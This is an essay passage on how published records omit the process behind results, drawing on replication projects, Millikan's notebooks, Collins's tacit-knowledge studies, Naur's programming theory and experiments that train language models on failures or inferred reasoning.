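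Even a full protocol was often not enough. The team began 76 experiments with instructions that outside experts had reviewed, but had to change the procedure in 51 of them and managed to make all the necessary changes in only 21 of those. In one experiment, for example, tumour cells would not take up a gene at the required level, even with new cells and advice from the original authors, and the team eventually gave up. Errington and colleagues suggest that in such cases the original finding may have been wrong, someone may have accidentally left out a step, or the result may have depended on a condition that nobody involved had noticed and that no document would therefore have recorded.

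In the end, the team completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. A replication took an average of 197 weeks, nearly four years, from choosing the paper to the acceptance of the results. This suggests how long it can take to rebuild a process from its published result, even with expert staff and some help from the people who did the original work.

However, the study measured only one part of the process, the details of how to carry out a step, such as the density of cells. Papers are supposed to include these details, but they rarely even try to explain why the laboratory chose one experiment over others, or how many months it spent on an approach it later dropped. The study did not measure how much of this other information is missing, but the share is probably larger.

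### Millikan's notebooks

Robert Millikan, an American physicist, published a precise measurement of the electron's charge in August 1913. He sprayed tiny drops of oil into a chamber where they picked up electric charge, and timed each drop as it fell under gravity and rose in an electric field. The charge on every drop was a whole multiple of the same small amount. The result mattered because Felix Ehrenhaft, a rival in Vienna, claimed to have found much smaller charges. Millikan won the Nobel Prize in 1923, partly for this work.

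Millikan's 1913 paper on the oil-drop experiment reported 58 drops. He wrote that "this is not a selected group of drops" and that the paper covered every drop observed over 60 consecutive days. His two notebooks from the experiments run from October 1911 to April 1912, and Caltech has published a facsimile of them as *Millikan 1*. According to *August, 1913*, a short history from the American Physical Society, the notebooks contain many more drops from those months than the paper does. Millikan's comments in the margins include "beauty publish" and "something wrong".

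Some writers consider this plain fraud. Others, including the Caltech physicist David Goodstein, who wrote *In Defense of Robert Andrews Millikan* (2000), think Millikan was right to leave out unreliable drops. Large drops fell too fast to time accurately, collisions with air molecules knocked very small ones about, and some runs ended before Millikan had a full set of measurements. Elsewhere the paper does describe the 58 as the drops with a complete series of observations, which is hard to reconcile with the other statement. Several scientists have calculated that including all the drops would hardly have changed the result.

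Both sides can therefore agree that Millikan's number was sound and that the paper gave a misleading account of how he reached it. The notebooks show him deciding, drop by drop, which measurements to trust. That judgement is a large part of an experimental physicist's skill, but the paper denies that he used it. Someone who learned the subject from the paper would think that a physicist measures every drop and takes the average.

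But the notebooks are also incomplete. Millikan wrote "Something wrong" without giving the reason, and people have argued about the reason ever since. The notebooks also contain no warning of a mistake that he did not know about. His value was about 0.6 percent too low, three times the uncertainty he stated, probably because he used an incorrect figure for the viscosity of air.

A language model is also likely to read far more text about the dispute than pages of the notebooks, because retellings of the story are easy to find and read, while the notebooks are handwritten tables with remarks in the margins. Segerstråle (1995), in *Good to the Last Drop?*, examined how various authors had retold the story and called the result "canned" teaching.

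### What chief executives remember

If nobody recorded a decision at the time, one way to learn about it is to ask the people who made it. The web contains many interviews, memoirs and company histories in which those involved explain what they did. Checking these accounts requires an earlier statement by the same person.

In *The Past Is the Past—Or Is It?*, Golden (1992) asked chief executives to report their firms' current strategies, then asked them two years later what those strategies had been. Fifty-eight percent of the later answers disagreed with the earlier ones, which Golden had validated. The errors seemed to follow a pattern, and Golden suggested that the executives had either forgotten or were presenting the past in a better light.

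Miller, Cardinal and Glick re-examined the study in *Retrospective reports in organizational research* (1997) and found the situation "not so dire". They argued that researchers can use people's recollections if the questions measure strategy reliably enough. An unreliable question produces disagreement between earlier and later answers even when nobody has forgotten anything. Suppose a questionnaire offers four types of strategy, and executives pick the right one 80 percent of the time. Their two answers will then disagree about 35 percent of the time. If they pick the right one only about 61 percent of the time, the answers will disagree 58 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that the original answers were as unreliable as the recollections. If the original answers were all correct, 58 percent of the recollections were wrong.

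Golden replied the same year, in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research*, that Miller and colleagues had not fully represented important parts of the original study. The rate of faulty memory is therefore uncertain, but probably below 58 percent.

Whether the errors are random matters more for training a model than how frequent they are. If executives simply forget, a model that reads a thousand accounts of similar decisions can average out much of the error, but the bias remains if they usually remember their decisions as wiser than they were. The reason for choosing one file layout over another is also presumably much easier to forget or embellish after two years than a firm's overall strategy, which its chief executive talks about constantly.

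### What failed experiments are worth to a model

If records of failures help a model, the effect should be measurable. Chemistry offers the clearest tests, because an attempted reaction takes hours or days and either produces the intended substance or doesn't.

Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues (2016), in *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*, compiled a decade of attempts in a laboratory at Haverford College in Pennsylvania to grow crystals containing vanadium and selenium. Many of the nearly 4,000 attempts had failed and were recorded only in notebooks. The researchers described each attempt by almost 300 properties, such as temperature and acidity, and trained a program to separate the conditions that had worked from those that had not. According to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*, when they tried new combinations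 of ingredients, the conditions the program recommended produced crystals in 89 percent of cases, against 78 percent for conditions the researchers chose.

The team also converted the program's rules into a flowchart that people could read, which led them to three new hypotheses. One was about how easily the electric charge in an ingredient shifts, which mattered in a way the chemists had not expected. So the discarded attempts contained knowledge that the people who made them had not extracted.

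This is good evidence that notebooks are valuable, but it doesn't show how much the failures contribute. The 89 percent comes from successes and failures together, and the comparison is with human judgement. Measuring the contribution of failures requires comparing a model that learns from them with one that doesn't.

Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*. They started with a language model trained to predict the products of chemical reactions from US patents, nearly all of them successful. Their first method continued training on successful reactions of a particular type. Their second used reinforcement learning, with scores from a small program trained to distinguish successful reactions from failed ones. The table gives the share of successful reactions that each model predicted correctly,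 averaged over five random divisions of the data.

| Reactions available for training | Learning from successes only | Learning from failures as well |
|---|---|---|
| 220 successes and 748 failures | 68.5% | 63.2% |
| 22 successes and 748 failures | 54.9% | 58.6% |

With only 22 successes, ordinary training did not improve the model, while the method that used failures improved it by nearly four percentage points. With 220 successes, ordinary training improved it by almost 14 points and did better than the other method. In this test, 198 additional successes helped considerably more than 748 failures. The failures were also somewhat artificial, since they came from a program's predictions of where a molecule would react.

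A second test used real laboratory screening, in which robots try many combinations of conditions, and counted a yield of 1 percent or less as a failure. Including the failures raised accuracy from 61.0 to 64.4 percent when successes were rare, and from 87.7 to 89.1 percent when they were common.

Toniato and colleagues add that the kind of failure matters. Pairing ingredients with a random, unrelated product teaches a model very little, because no chemist would expect that outcome. A near miss, where the same ingredients gave a similar but unintended product, shows the boundary between success and failure. The equivalent for long projects would be two teams that started in similar positions and made one different decision. Such pairs must be rare, though the archives of closed startups might contain a few. Failures helped most in the first test when successes were scarce, and successful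 long projects are scarcer than successful reactions. But failed projects may be harder to learn from, because a project can fail for any of a hundred reasons, whereas a failed reaction has one set of conditions and a clear result.

Chemists have been slow to act on these findings. Haverford put its reactions in a public database, and Raber's *Haverford College Researchers Mine Failed Experiments to Predict New Synthetic Materials Reactions* reported that the team hoped other laboratories would add their failures. A recent review, *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation*, still finds that collections of reactions systematically exclude failed attempts and working details such as how the ingredients were mixed. As a result, models make confident but wrong predictions about unfamiliar molecules. *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence*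 says that getting chemists to publish failures will take a long change of culture.

Private records can also be unbalanced. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* analyses 66,000 logged experiments from a service that chemists turn to mainly when their first attempts have failed, so easy reactions are underrepresented. A model trained on such logs, or on the archives of bankrupt companies, could overestimate how hard the work is.

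### Medawar's charge against the scientific paper

In 1963, the British biologist Peter Medawar gave a radio talk called "Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?" He argued that the usual form of a paper misrepresents the thinking that led to the work, not that scientists invent their facts.

A conventional paper describes its methods, presents its results without comment, and leaves their interpretation to the final discussion. This order suggests that the scientist gathered facts with an open mind and then drew a conclusion from them. Medawar thought that scientists instead start with a guess and use it to decide which of the endless possible observations are worth making. He therefore wanted the discussion to come first.

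Medawar wrote from his experience as a scientist and gave no measurements, but the cancer project later produced a small piece of evidence on how knowing a result alters reasoning. Its team submitted its plans for expert review before doing the experiments, and its results for a second review afterwards. One plan tested a drug on cells from Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer. The team could not get all the cell lines the original researchers had used, so it proposed others from the same disease, and no reviewer objected. When the results did not match the original, reviewers suggested that the different cell lines explained the difference. They also criticised the timing of one experiment, although the original had used the same timing.

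The reviewers may have been right about the cell lines, and Errington and colleagues say that only further tests could settle the question. But a paper written after the results would probably have presented the choice as a weakness that was obvious from the start. The journal, *eLife*, published both sets of reviews, so readers can see that this had not been obvious to anyone.

Publishing a plan in advance partly achieves the order that Medawar wanted, because the choice of method comes before the outcome, as in a lab notebook. The cancer project published 29 of these plans, called Registered Reports, covering 87 experiments. However, a plan gives the reasons for the chosen design and usually leaves out the designs that its authors rejected.

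### The search behind a proof

A mathematical proof contains every step needed to reach its conclusion, but not the steps taken to find the proof. In *Learning the Mathematical Process* (Computational Complexity, 2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls spending weeks on some theorems and writing up only the last day's work.

The mathematician Eduardo Sontag describes what might fill such weeks in an essay written with the help of an AI system. A researcher makes a conjecture and finds a proof that almost works, then notices a gap and finds a counterexample. The researcher changes the conjecture, reaches another dead end, runs some calculations on a computer, and finally restates the problem in a way that reveals the right theorem. The paper contains the theorem and its proof. Because journals don't publish failed strategies, mathematicians keep trying arguments that others have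 already abandoned.

The same gap appears in collections designed for training AI. Frieder, Bayer and colleagues (2024), in *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, find that these typically pair a problem with its solution or a theorem with its proof. They lack examples of other mathematical work, such as proposing intermediate conjectures, looking for counterexamples, and spotting analogies with other theorems. Frieder and colleagues wrote that collections describing these intermediate stages "do not exist at all currently". Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, make a similar point about published mathematics. They add that a computer can check a proof much more easily than it can judge a hunch or a strategy, which makes these skills harder to teach by reinforcement learning as well as from text.

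Frieder and colleagues propose collecting more "motivated proofs", an idea that the mathematician George Pólya introduced in 1949. In a motivated proof, the writer explains before each step why someone might think of it. For example, a proof might begin by defining a strange function and only later show that it has the right properties. A motivated version would begin with the properties and show how they lead to the function. The writer may have found the function another way, so a motivated proof can teach well even if it is inaccurate as history. Such proofs may be enough to teach a model to search, but they would not show how long a mathematician should persist with an approach before giving up.

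Sontag proposes recording the actual search instead. Proof assistants such as Lean, which check each step of an argument by computer, could store every conjecture, counterexample and abandoned branch that an AI system produces, along with exactly where each attempt failed. Mathematics suits this unusually well because a mathematician can often say precisely why an argument fails, while the programmer with the failed index could say only that it was still too slow after three weeks.

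Fortnow considers a more intrusive method, recording everything that mathematicians say and write, but doubts that even this would be enough, because most breakthroughs happen inside someone's head and the person can rarely explain them afterwards. In December 2025 he suggested that machines might have to learn as graduate students do, through repeated failure. This prediction was tested soon afterwards, in 2026.

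### Records that include the false starts

Some researchers do publish their false starts. The best-known examples in mathematics are the Polymath projects, in which volunteers solve a problem together in public. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, started the first on a blog in early 2009, asking for a new proof of a theorem about patterns that must appear in any large enough grid. He asked participants to post ideas as they had them, including ones that might not work. Within 37 days, according to Michael Nielsen's book *Reinventing Discovery*, 27 people had written about 800 comments totaling some 170,000 words. Their proof appeared in a leading journal under the shared name D.H.J. Polymath.

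This record meets all three criteria because people wrote down their ideas, anyone can read them, and the dated comments preserve the order of the discussion. The projects that stalled are still online. The fifth project, on whether a sequence of plus and minus ones can stay balanced in a certain sense, ended without an answer. Five years later Terence Tao solved the problem using a step the project had worked out, which is unusually direct evidence that a published failure can be useful.

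By 2018 there had been only 16 numbered Polymath projects. If each had produced as much text as the first, they would total under 4 million tokens. The Dolma collection has 70 billion tokens of scientific papers, about 20,000 times as many. The projects are also not typical of mathematics. The organisers looked for problems that many people could work on at once, and participants knew that strangers, some of them famous, were reading. Most mathematicians work alone or with a few colleagues, and would probably not post an idea they suspected was silly.

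Gowers has also recorded videos of himself solving problems, as a reader pointed out under Fortnow's post. The videos capture his reasoning as it happens, which is even closer to what a model would need. However, the reader mentions only a few, and a problem that suits a recording would probably take hours rather than months.

Open notebooks are the laboratory equivalent. Wilkinson (2010), a physics student, repeated Millikan's oil-drop experiment for a course and kept the notebook on OpenWetWare, a website where scientists share their working notes. A reviewer praised its quick notes about changes of procedure and bad data points. The dispute over Millikan's paper arose because it left such things out. But Wilkinson was using a commercial kit to measure a number found in textbooks, and no one's career depended on which drops were included. Scientists with a rival, as Millikan had in Vienna,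 have stronger reasons to keep their notes private. There is no good count of open notebooks, but the reviews of chemistry data suggest that they remain rare.

The cancer project is a better example of professional research. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* describes what happened to the 11 papers whose replications the team did not complete. The team stopped work on four without any results, got incomplete results for two, and finished only some of the experiments for the other five. In another replication, the team injected mice with tumour cells that were supposed to glow, so that it could follow the disease. The mice fell ill, but no glow appeared. The team then selected brighter cells, ran a small trial to find the right timing, and tried again. It published all three stages because it had promised to publish whatever happened, which few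 laboratories do.

Post-mortems, which teams write at the end of a project to say what went well and badly, are much more common, especially among makers of video games. For a dataset published in 2020, Cristiano Politowski and colleagues read more than 200 of them, written over 20 years, and extracted 1,035 problems, or about five for each game, though many of the games had taken years to make. Most post-mortems describe games that were released, so, like other published accounts of successes, they underrepresent projects that were abandoned. The teams also wrote them after learning how the game had sold, which affected whether an early risk looked brave or foolish.

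## Field studies of knowledge that was never written down

Even an honest post-mortem contains only what its writers noticed and could put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that much of skill is knowledge people cannot put into words, which he called tacit. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he pointed out that people can ride a bicycle or swim without being able to say how they keep their balance or stay afloat. His best-known statement of the idea, "we can know more than we can tell", is in his 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension*, which also gives the example of recognising a face among a million others without knowing how.

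If running a months-long project depends largely on tacit knowledge, text can teach only part of the skill, and buying more archives would help less than buyers hope. Sociologists have looked for tacit knowledge by following scientists who tried to repeat someone else's work.

### Unsaid, bodily and shared knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins has studied such scientists since 1971. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates three things that Polanyi's term covers.

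Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that an expert could put into words but hasn't. The expert may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that a learner needs to hear it.

Somatic tacit knowledge is what a body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks science can describe it in principle. The description may not help a person much, because nobody learns to ride from a formula, but an engineer could use it to build a machine with the same ability.

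Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal depends on what local people accept as good bread. Collins doubts that anyone can make such knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that a genius might find a way tomorrow.

Most skilled work mixes all three. They feel alike to a learner, who in each case has to spend time with someone who already knows, but they have quite different consequences for a reader who has only text.

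| Kind | In the storage project | What text can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | The reason for the layout, mentioned only on the phone | All of it, if someone writes it down |
| Somatic | Very little, because the work happens at a keyboard | A description, but no practice |
| Collective | The team's sense of when the program is good enough to release | Whatever part of the team's talk reaches writing |

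### A laser that nobody built from a paper

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at ordinary atmospheric pressure. It was small and cost £500 to £2,000, most of which went on standard equipment. Someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the skill of building TEA lasers reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, by asking each for the names of others. He found no more when he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked grant applications and searched the literature. He interviewed people at all seven laboratories, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique on.

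Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had already been published. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff or students with one. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser, and they failed.

Scientists withheld some knowledge deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that its writers did the work, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered every question visitors asked but volunteered nothing, so the visitors missed whatever they did not know to ask about.

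Other details went unmentioned because they seemed too obvious or too minor. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes a circuit diagram in which a line joins a heavy capacitor to an electrode. A reader would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench, but the connecting lead would then be too long for the laser to work. Builders who had visited a working laser used a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

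Written instructions could also be too exact. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to follow them very precisely. A British group found the machining impossible. Another British group had filed the electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimates that the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

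Some of the knowledge did not exist yet. One of the laser's developers had four conflicting theories of how it worked.

Collins later judged that a lot of what the laser builders lacked was relational knowledge, meaning knowledge that could have been written down. This makes the study weaker evidence for the limits of text than its fame suggests. A sentence about the length of the lead would have solved one problem, and a reader who thought hard enough about inductance might have solved it without that sentence. Collins also chose a new experimental field because it suited his argument, and he does not claim that building the laser from papers was impossible. By 1974 a journal had published an unusually detailed guide, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. When scientists at one American laboratory set out to follow it, they first telephoned its writers to ask whether the tolerances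 were correct, and after the call they decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away. For about twenty years a group at Moscow State University reported values of up to 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> for sapphire. Physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors wanted a material like that for their mirrors, but until the summer of 1999 no group elsewhere had measured more than about 5 × 10<sup>7</sup>, and some physicists doubted the Russian figures.

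For *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) followed a Glasgow group as it tried to close the gap, interviewing its members and watching some of the measurements. In the summer of 1998 members of the group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high value. The visitor left a piece of sapphire behind, and the group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging it, without getting above 2 × 10<sup>7</sup>. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece had never been as good as he had said. He returned the next summer with a different piece, and after another week they measured more than 10<sup>8</sup>. Within three months a Glasgow physicist had repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

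The crystal hangs from a loop of thread, and nearly all faults in the setup drain energy into the thread or its clamp. The visitor used a much shorter thread than the Glasgow group, so he lost fewer attempts to unlucky lengths. He ran his trials at a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time, and used the best vacuum only for the final measurement. He also greased the thread, sometimes by running it behind his ear or across the bridge of his nose. Some people's skin worked better than others', and the laboratory notebook has entries such as "switched from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

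Two of these details were already in print. The Moscow group's 1985 book recommended a fatty film where the thread touches the crystal, suggested pork fat, and included a diagram with a very short thread. But a reader could easily take the diagram for a sketch not drawn to scale, and the book did not specify how much fat was enough. One of the Glasgow physicists could judge the amount from the band of grease the thread left behind.

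Most of all, the group learned patience. Before the visits, they would have been tempted to accept a value if several runs in one morning agreed on it. The Moscow physicist would keep changing the set-up by tiny amounts for days before he believed such a result. Collins also reports another physicist's remark that an earlier kind of laser takes so long to line up that nobody would believe it could work without already knowing that it did.

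Collins attributes the twenty-year delay only partly to missing tacit knowledge. The Cold War had limited contact, and physicists elsewhere could not rule out that the Russian crystals were special. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported repeating the result independently with tungsten wire, so personal contact was not strictly necessary.

As a remedy, he proposes that experimenters add a few lines saying how hard a result was to get. In his invented example, the first success took 17 months and about 165 day-long runs, after which a new sample typically took seven two-hour runs. Such lines would provide process information about when to give up, which the storage program's records omit completely. A model that had read how long a thousand people struggled before their indexes worked would have some basis for judging whether three weeks on the failed index was too short.

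### Skill that retires

Knowledge that passes mainly between people can also be lost. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue this from the history of weapons programmes and from interviews with American designers. Textbook physics would survive if all design work stopped. But if the designers retired without training successors, their judgement would be lost, and anyone who started again would be closer to reinventing the weapons than to copying them.

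*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary by Mackenzie and Spinardi, reports that the weapons laboratories had computer programs of up to a million lines to assist with design, but the designers insisted that these still required human judgement. The United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling quickly.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also note that countries trying to copy an existing design took longer than the project that created it, even when they had a detailed description. However, those countries had other difficulties too, so the delay is not a measure of missing skill alone. Experts also have some interest in believing they are indispensable. The argument is more convincing about the time and effort needed to rebuild the skill than about whether it can be rebuilt, since people did rebuild it each time, through practice.

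### What a program's text leaves out

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argues in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with its part of the world. He calls this understanding a theory and regards the code and its documents as secondary.

Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. One group had written a good compiler for a programming language. A second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, and received the full code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. In several major cases the second group proposed additions that ignored facilities the documents discussed at length. The original programmers saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing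 structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made the structure useless.

The other example is a system of about 200,000 lines of code that monitored industrial production. The programmers who found its faults had worked on it full time for years. They relied on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other document that would help them. Customers' programmers, who had the documents and full guidance, regularly got stuck on problems that the experienced programmers solved easily.

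According to Naur, programmers who hold the theory of a program can explain which part of the world each piece of it corresponds to, justify why each piece is as it is, and see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. He argues that the documents do not enable others to do these things.

The power-cut guarantee in the storage project is an example of the last of these. The append layout leaves old records untouched, so a power cut can damage only what the program was writing at that moment. Someone who understands this would have the program check the end of the file each time it starts. A newcomer might instead add a second copy of every record, which is slower and makes every later change harder. Both versions keep the customer's records safe and would pass the same test, so reinforcement learning based on that test would reward both equally.

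Naur concludes that rebuilding a program's theory from its documents alone is "strictly impossible". A few lines later he describes it as costly and likely to produce a different theory from the original. This claim is much weaker and probably right, and a different theory may still work well. His evidence is two cases that he lived through or heard about from the people involved, and he doesn't compare them with a group that succeeded from documents.

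His deeper argument is that recognising a similarity between two situations cannot be reduced to rules, any more than recognising faces, tunes or the taste of wine can. This was a strong objection to the computer systems of 1985, which mostly followed rules written by people. It applies much less to systems that learn from examples. Software trained on photographs now recognises faces very well, and no one first had to put into words the knowledge of faces that Polanyi described.

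### Learning what nobody stated

Grammar is the clearest case of a model learning an unwritten skill from text. In the sapphire study, Collins described a kind of knowledge that people pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation, such as how to form acceptable phrases in one's native language. Language models now do this fluently, though no grammar book contains all the rules. Predicting billions of sentences is arguably a form of unconscious imitation, so the example may still describe how the skill spreads, but it is no longer a reason to think that a learner needs human company.

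Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, considers whether this amounts to tacit knowledge. According to the summary in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Budding argues that a model can meet the philosopher Martin Davies's definition, which roughly requires one internal structure to lie behind all the cases a rule covers. Davies denied that neural networks could meet it.

Text records grammar completely, but very little of how people manage projects, because grammar has two advantages that few project skills share. First, grammatical constructions recur often. GPT-3's training text contained something like 15 billion sentences, at about 20 tokens each, so a construction that occurs in one sentence in ten thousand would still appear 1.5 million times. Second, every sentence shows its writer using grammar.

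| Project skill | How widely it recurs | What it leaves in public text |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a fault clearly | Millions of cases | The description itself |
| Choosing between two file layouts | Thousands of projects | The chosen design, sometimes the reasons |
| Cutting a plan when time is short | Nearly every project | Perhaps a missing feature |
| Knowing when to abandon an approach | Nearly every project | Usually nothing |
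| Knowing whose estimates to double | One team | Nothing |
| Remembering what a customer was promised | One customer | Nothing |

A model can learn the skills at the top of the table the way it learns grammar. The two at the bottom depend on one organisation's history, so it can't learn them from general reading. New employees lack them too, and learn them by asking around, reading old emails and noticing who is usually late. A model working inside the company could do the same if it had learned how to find such things out, a skill that recurs everywhere.

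The middle of the table is harder. Every team has to cut plans and abandon approaches, but very little of this appears in public text. The Moscow physicist's patience was a skill of this kind. Many experimenters must share it, but their papers leave it out. Coding agent logs and private company archives might help more here than anywhere else, because they can record what happened in the days before someone gave up.

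Collins still thinks that text leaves out something essential. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, accepts that language models handle language very well, but argues that learning from the internet is not the same as growing up in a society. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, apply this argument to science. In a 2014 study, gravitational-wave physicists explained how they had decided to ignore a paper from the fringe of their field. They relied largely on judgement formed by talking within a small group of experts, and language models have no access to those conversations. Similarly, a company's staff may know which plans nobody takes seriously. Many firms now transcribe their meetings, so some of this talk is written down.

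In 2023 ChatGPT failed on an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known probability puzzle about choosing a door. About a year later, models solved it. Collins and Thorne attribute this to people having written about the altered puzzle, or having corrected the models by hand, rather than to better reasoning. They then invented a new variant, on which models and people gave starkly different answers, and they expect models to match people on it soon. But anyone who thinks the models are learning to reason would expect the same, so a later success would not show which explanation is right.

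Collins's own career suggests how much someone can learn through talk without practice. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) argues that a person can learn a community's language without being able to do what its members do. The newsletter *faking versus making* describes how he later tested this. Physicists wrote roughly six questions on gravitational waves and emailed them to Collins and to a physicist, who answered without looking anything up. Most of the physicists who judged the answers failed to identify Collins, a sociologist. He had learned the subject largely by talking to physicists for decades, so the test does not show that reading is enough, but it does show that good answers to experts' questions are weak evidence that someone can do the experts' work.

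### Novices with a language model

Trials that give novices a language model can show whether people can learn practical skills through text. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems at a computer. Those with a language model got about 17 percent right, compared with about 5 percent for those with ordinary internet access.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested hands-on laboratory work instead. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a series of biology tasks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet with leading language models and 76 to use it without language models. The people who judged the results did not know which group each participant was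 in.

Four participants with language models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the main sequence of tasks, a difference well within what chance would produce. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Its members were also more likely to reach the later steps of each task. Pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that a language model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

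So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit, and it used mid-2025 models, which newer ones have overtaken. The result also combines several possible failures. A model may not know something, a novice may not know how to ask for it, or a novice may receive a perfect explanation and still lack the manual skill to carry it out. Manual skill matters much less for the storage program than for a laboratory. Over the weeks, participants who had the models came to think that they helped less, while those who did not became more convinced that they would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

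## Training experiments that add the missing steps

If nobody wrote down the reason for a decision, a developer can have one language model guess it and then train another on the guess. For the storage program, a model might read the final code and write a paragraph on why a team would add new records at the end of a file. Researchers have tested this idea on maths pages and general web text. Others have used public histories to reconstruct the steps behind code changes, or recorded AI agents at work. The tasks in their tests take minutes or hours, so the results give little direct evidence about six-month projects.

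### Thoughts between the passages

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat human writing as the compressed result of a much longer process of thinking. They call the text X and the thoughts behind it Z. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model the probability of X. Their latent thought model learns the probability of Z and X together, where a latent thought is reasoning that lay behind a text but does not appear in it. The procedure has four steps:

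1. A program cuts each document into passages of about eight sentences.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reads a passage and the three before it, and writes the missing background knowledge and the reasoning that leads to the passage.
3. The program flips a coin and inserts these thoughts, between special markers, either before the passage or after it.
4. The new model trains on the combined text by predicting the next token, as in ordinary pretraining.

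When the thoughts come first, the model practises using them to predict the passage. When they come after, it practises working out the thoughts from the passage, so it can later write thoughts for new text.

One page in the collection explains a statistical method for simplifying data. It tells readers to shift the data so that the average is zero, and says only that otherwise they can't find the best answer. GPT-4o-mini's thought explains that the spread calculated from unshifted data would partly reflect where the average lies.

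Ruan and colleagues tested the method on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters that had no special training in mathematics. Most versions of the model were trained on the same 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages, in different forms, and each version was trained for up to 8 billion tokens. The table gives the share of problems solved on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

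| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The same pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Pages that GPT-4o-mini rewrote in four styles | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| 8 billion tokens of fresh pages, without repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Pages that GPT-4o-mini rewrote with reasoning steps | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Pages with thoughts between the passages | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The model trained with added thoughts did better than one trained on nearly 17 times as many different pages. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote the reasoning in the fourth row, and that reasoning alone accounts for about 14 of the 20 points gained on MATH. The other six seem to come from pairing each thought with its own passage. When the researchers mixed the same thoughts with unrelated passages, the score fell to 22.4 percent.

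### Training without a stronger teacher

GPT-4o-mini already knew far more mathematics than TinyLlama, so part of the gain may be the teacher's knowledge, with little to do with what the pages imply. Ruan and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by having the model write its own thoughts. They first trained TinyLlama on 240 million tokens of pages with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, to show it what to do. The model then wrote four candidate thoughts for each passage in a new set of 1.92 billion tokens, and gave each candidate a weight:

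w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X)

The numerator of each candidate's weight is the probability that the model gives to the thought followed by the passage. The denominator is the probability that the model writes that thought after reading the passage. The procedure picks one candidate at random, in proportion to the weights, and trains a fresh copy of TinyLlama on the result. That copy writes the thoughts for the next round.

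Suppose the candidates for a passage include a vague thought ("this step matters") and a specific one. These probabilities are invented and far larger than real ones. The vague thought has a 1 percent chance of appearing and gives the passage a 0.1 percent chance, and the model writes it 5 percent of the time after reading the passage. Its weight is 0.01 × 0.001 / 0.05 = 0.0002. The specific thought has a 0.1 percent chance of appearing and gives the passage a 10 percent chance, and the model writes it 2 percent of the time after reading the passage. Its weight is 0.001 × 0.1 / 0.02 = 0.005, so the procedure picks it 25 times as often.

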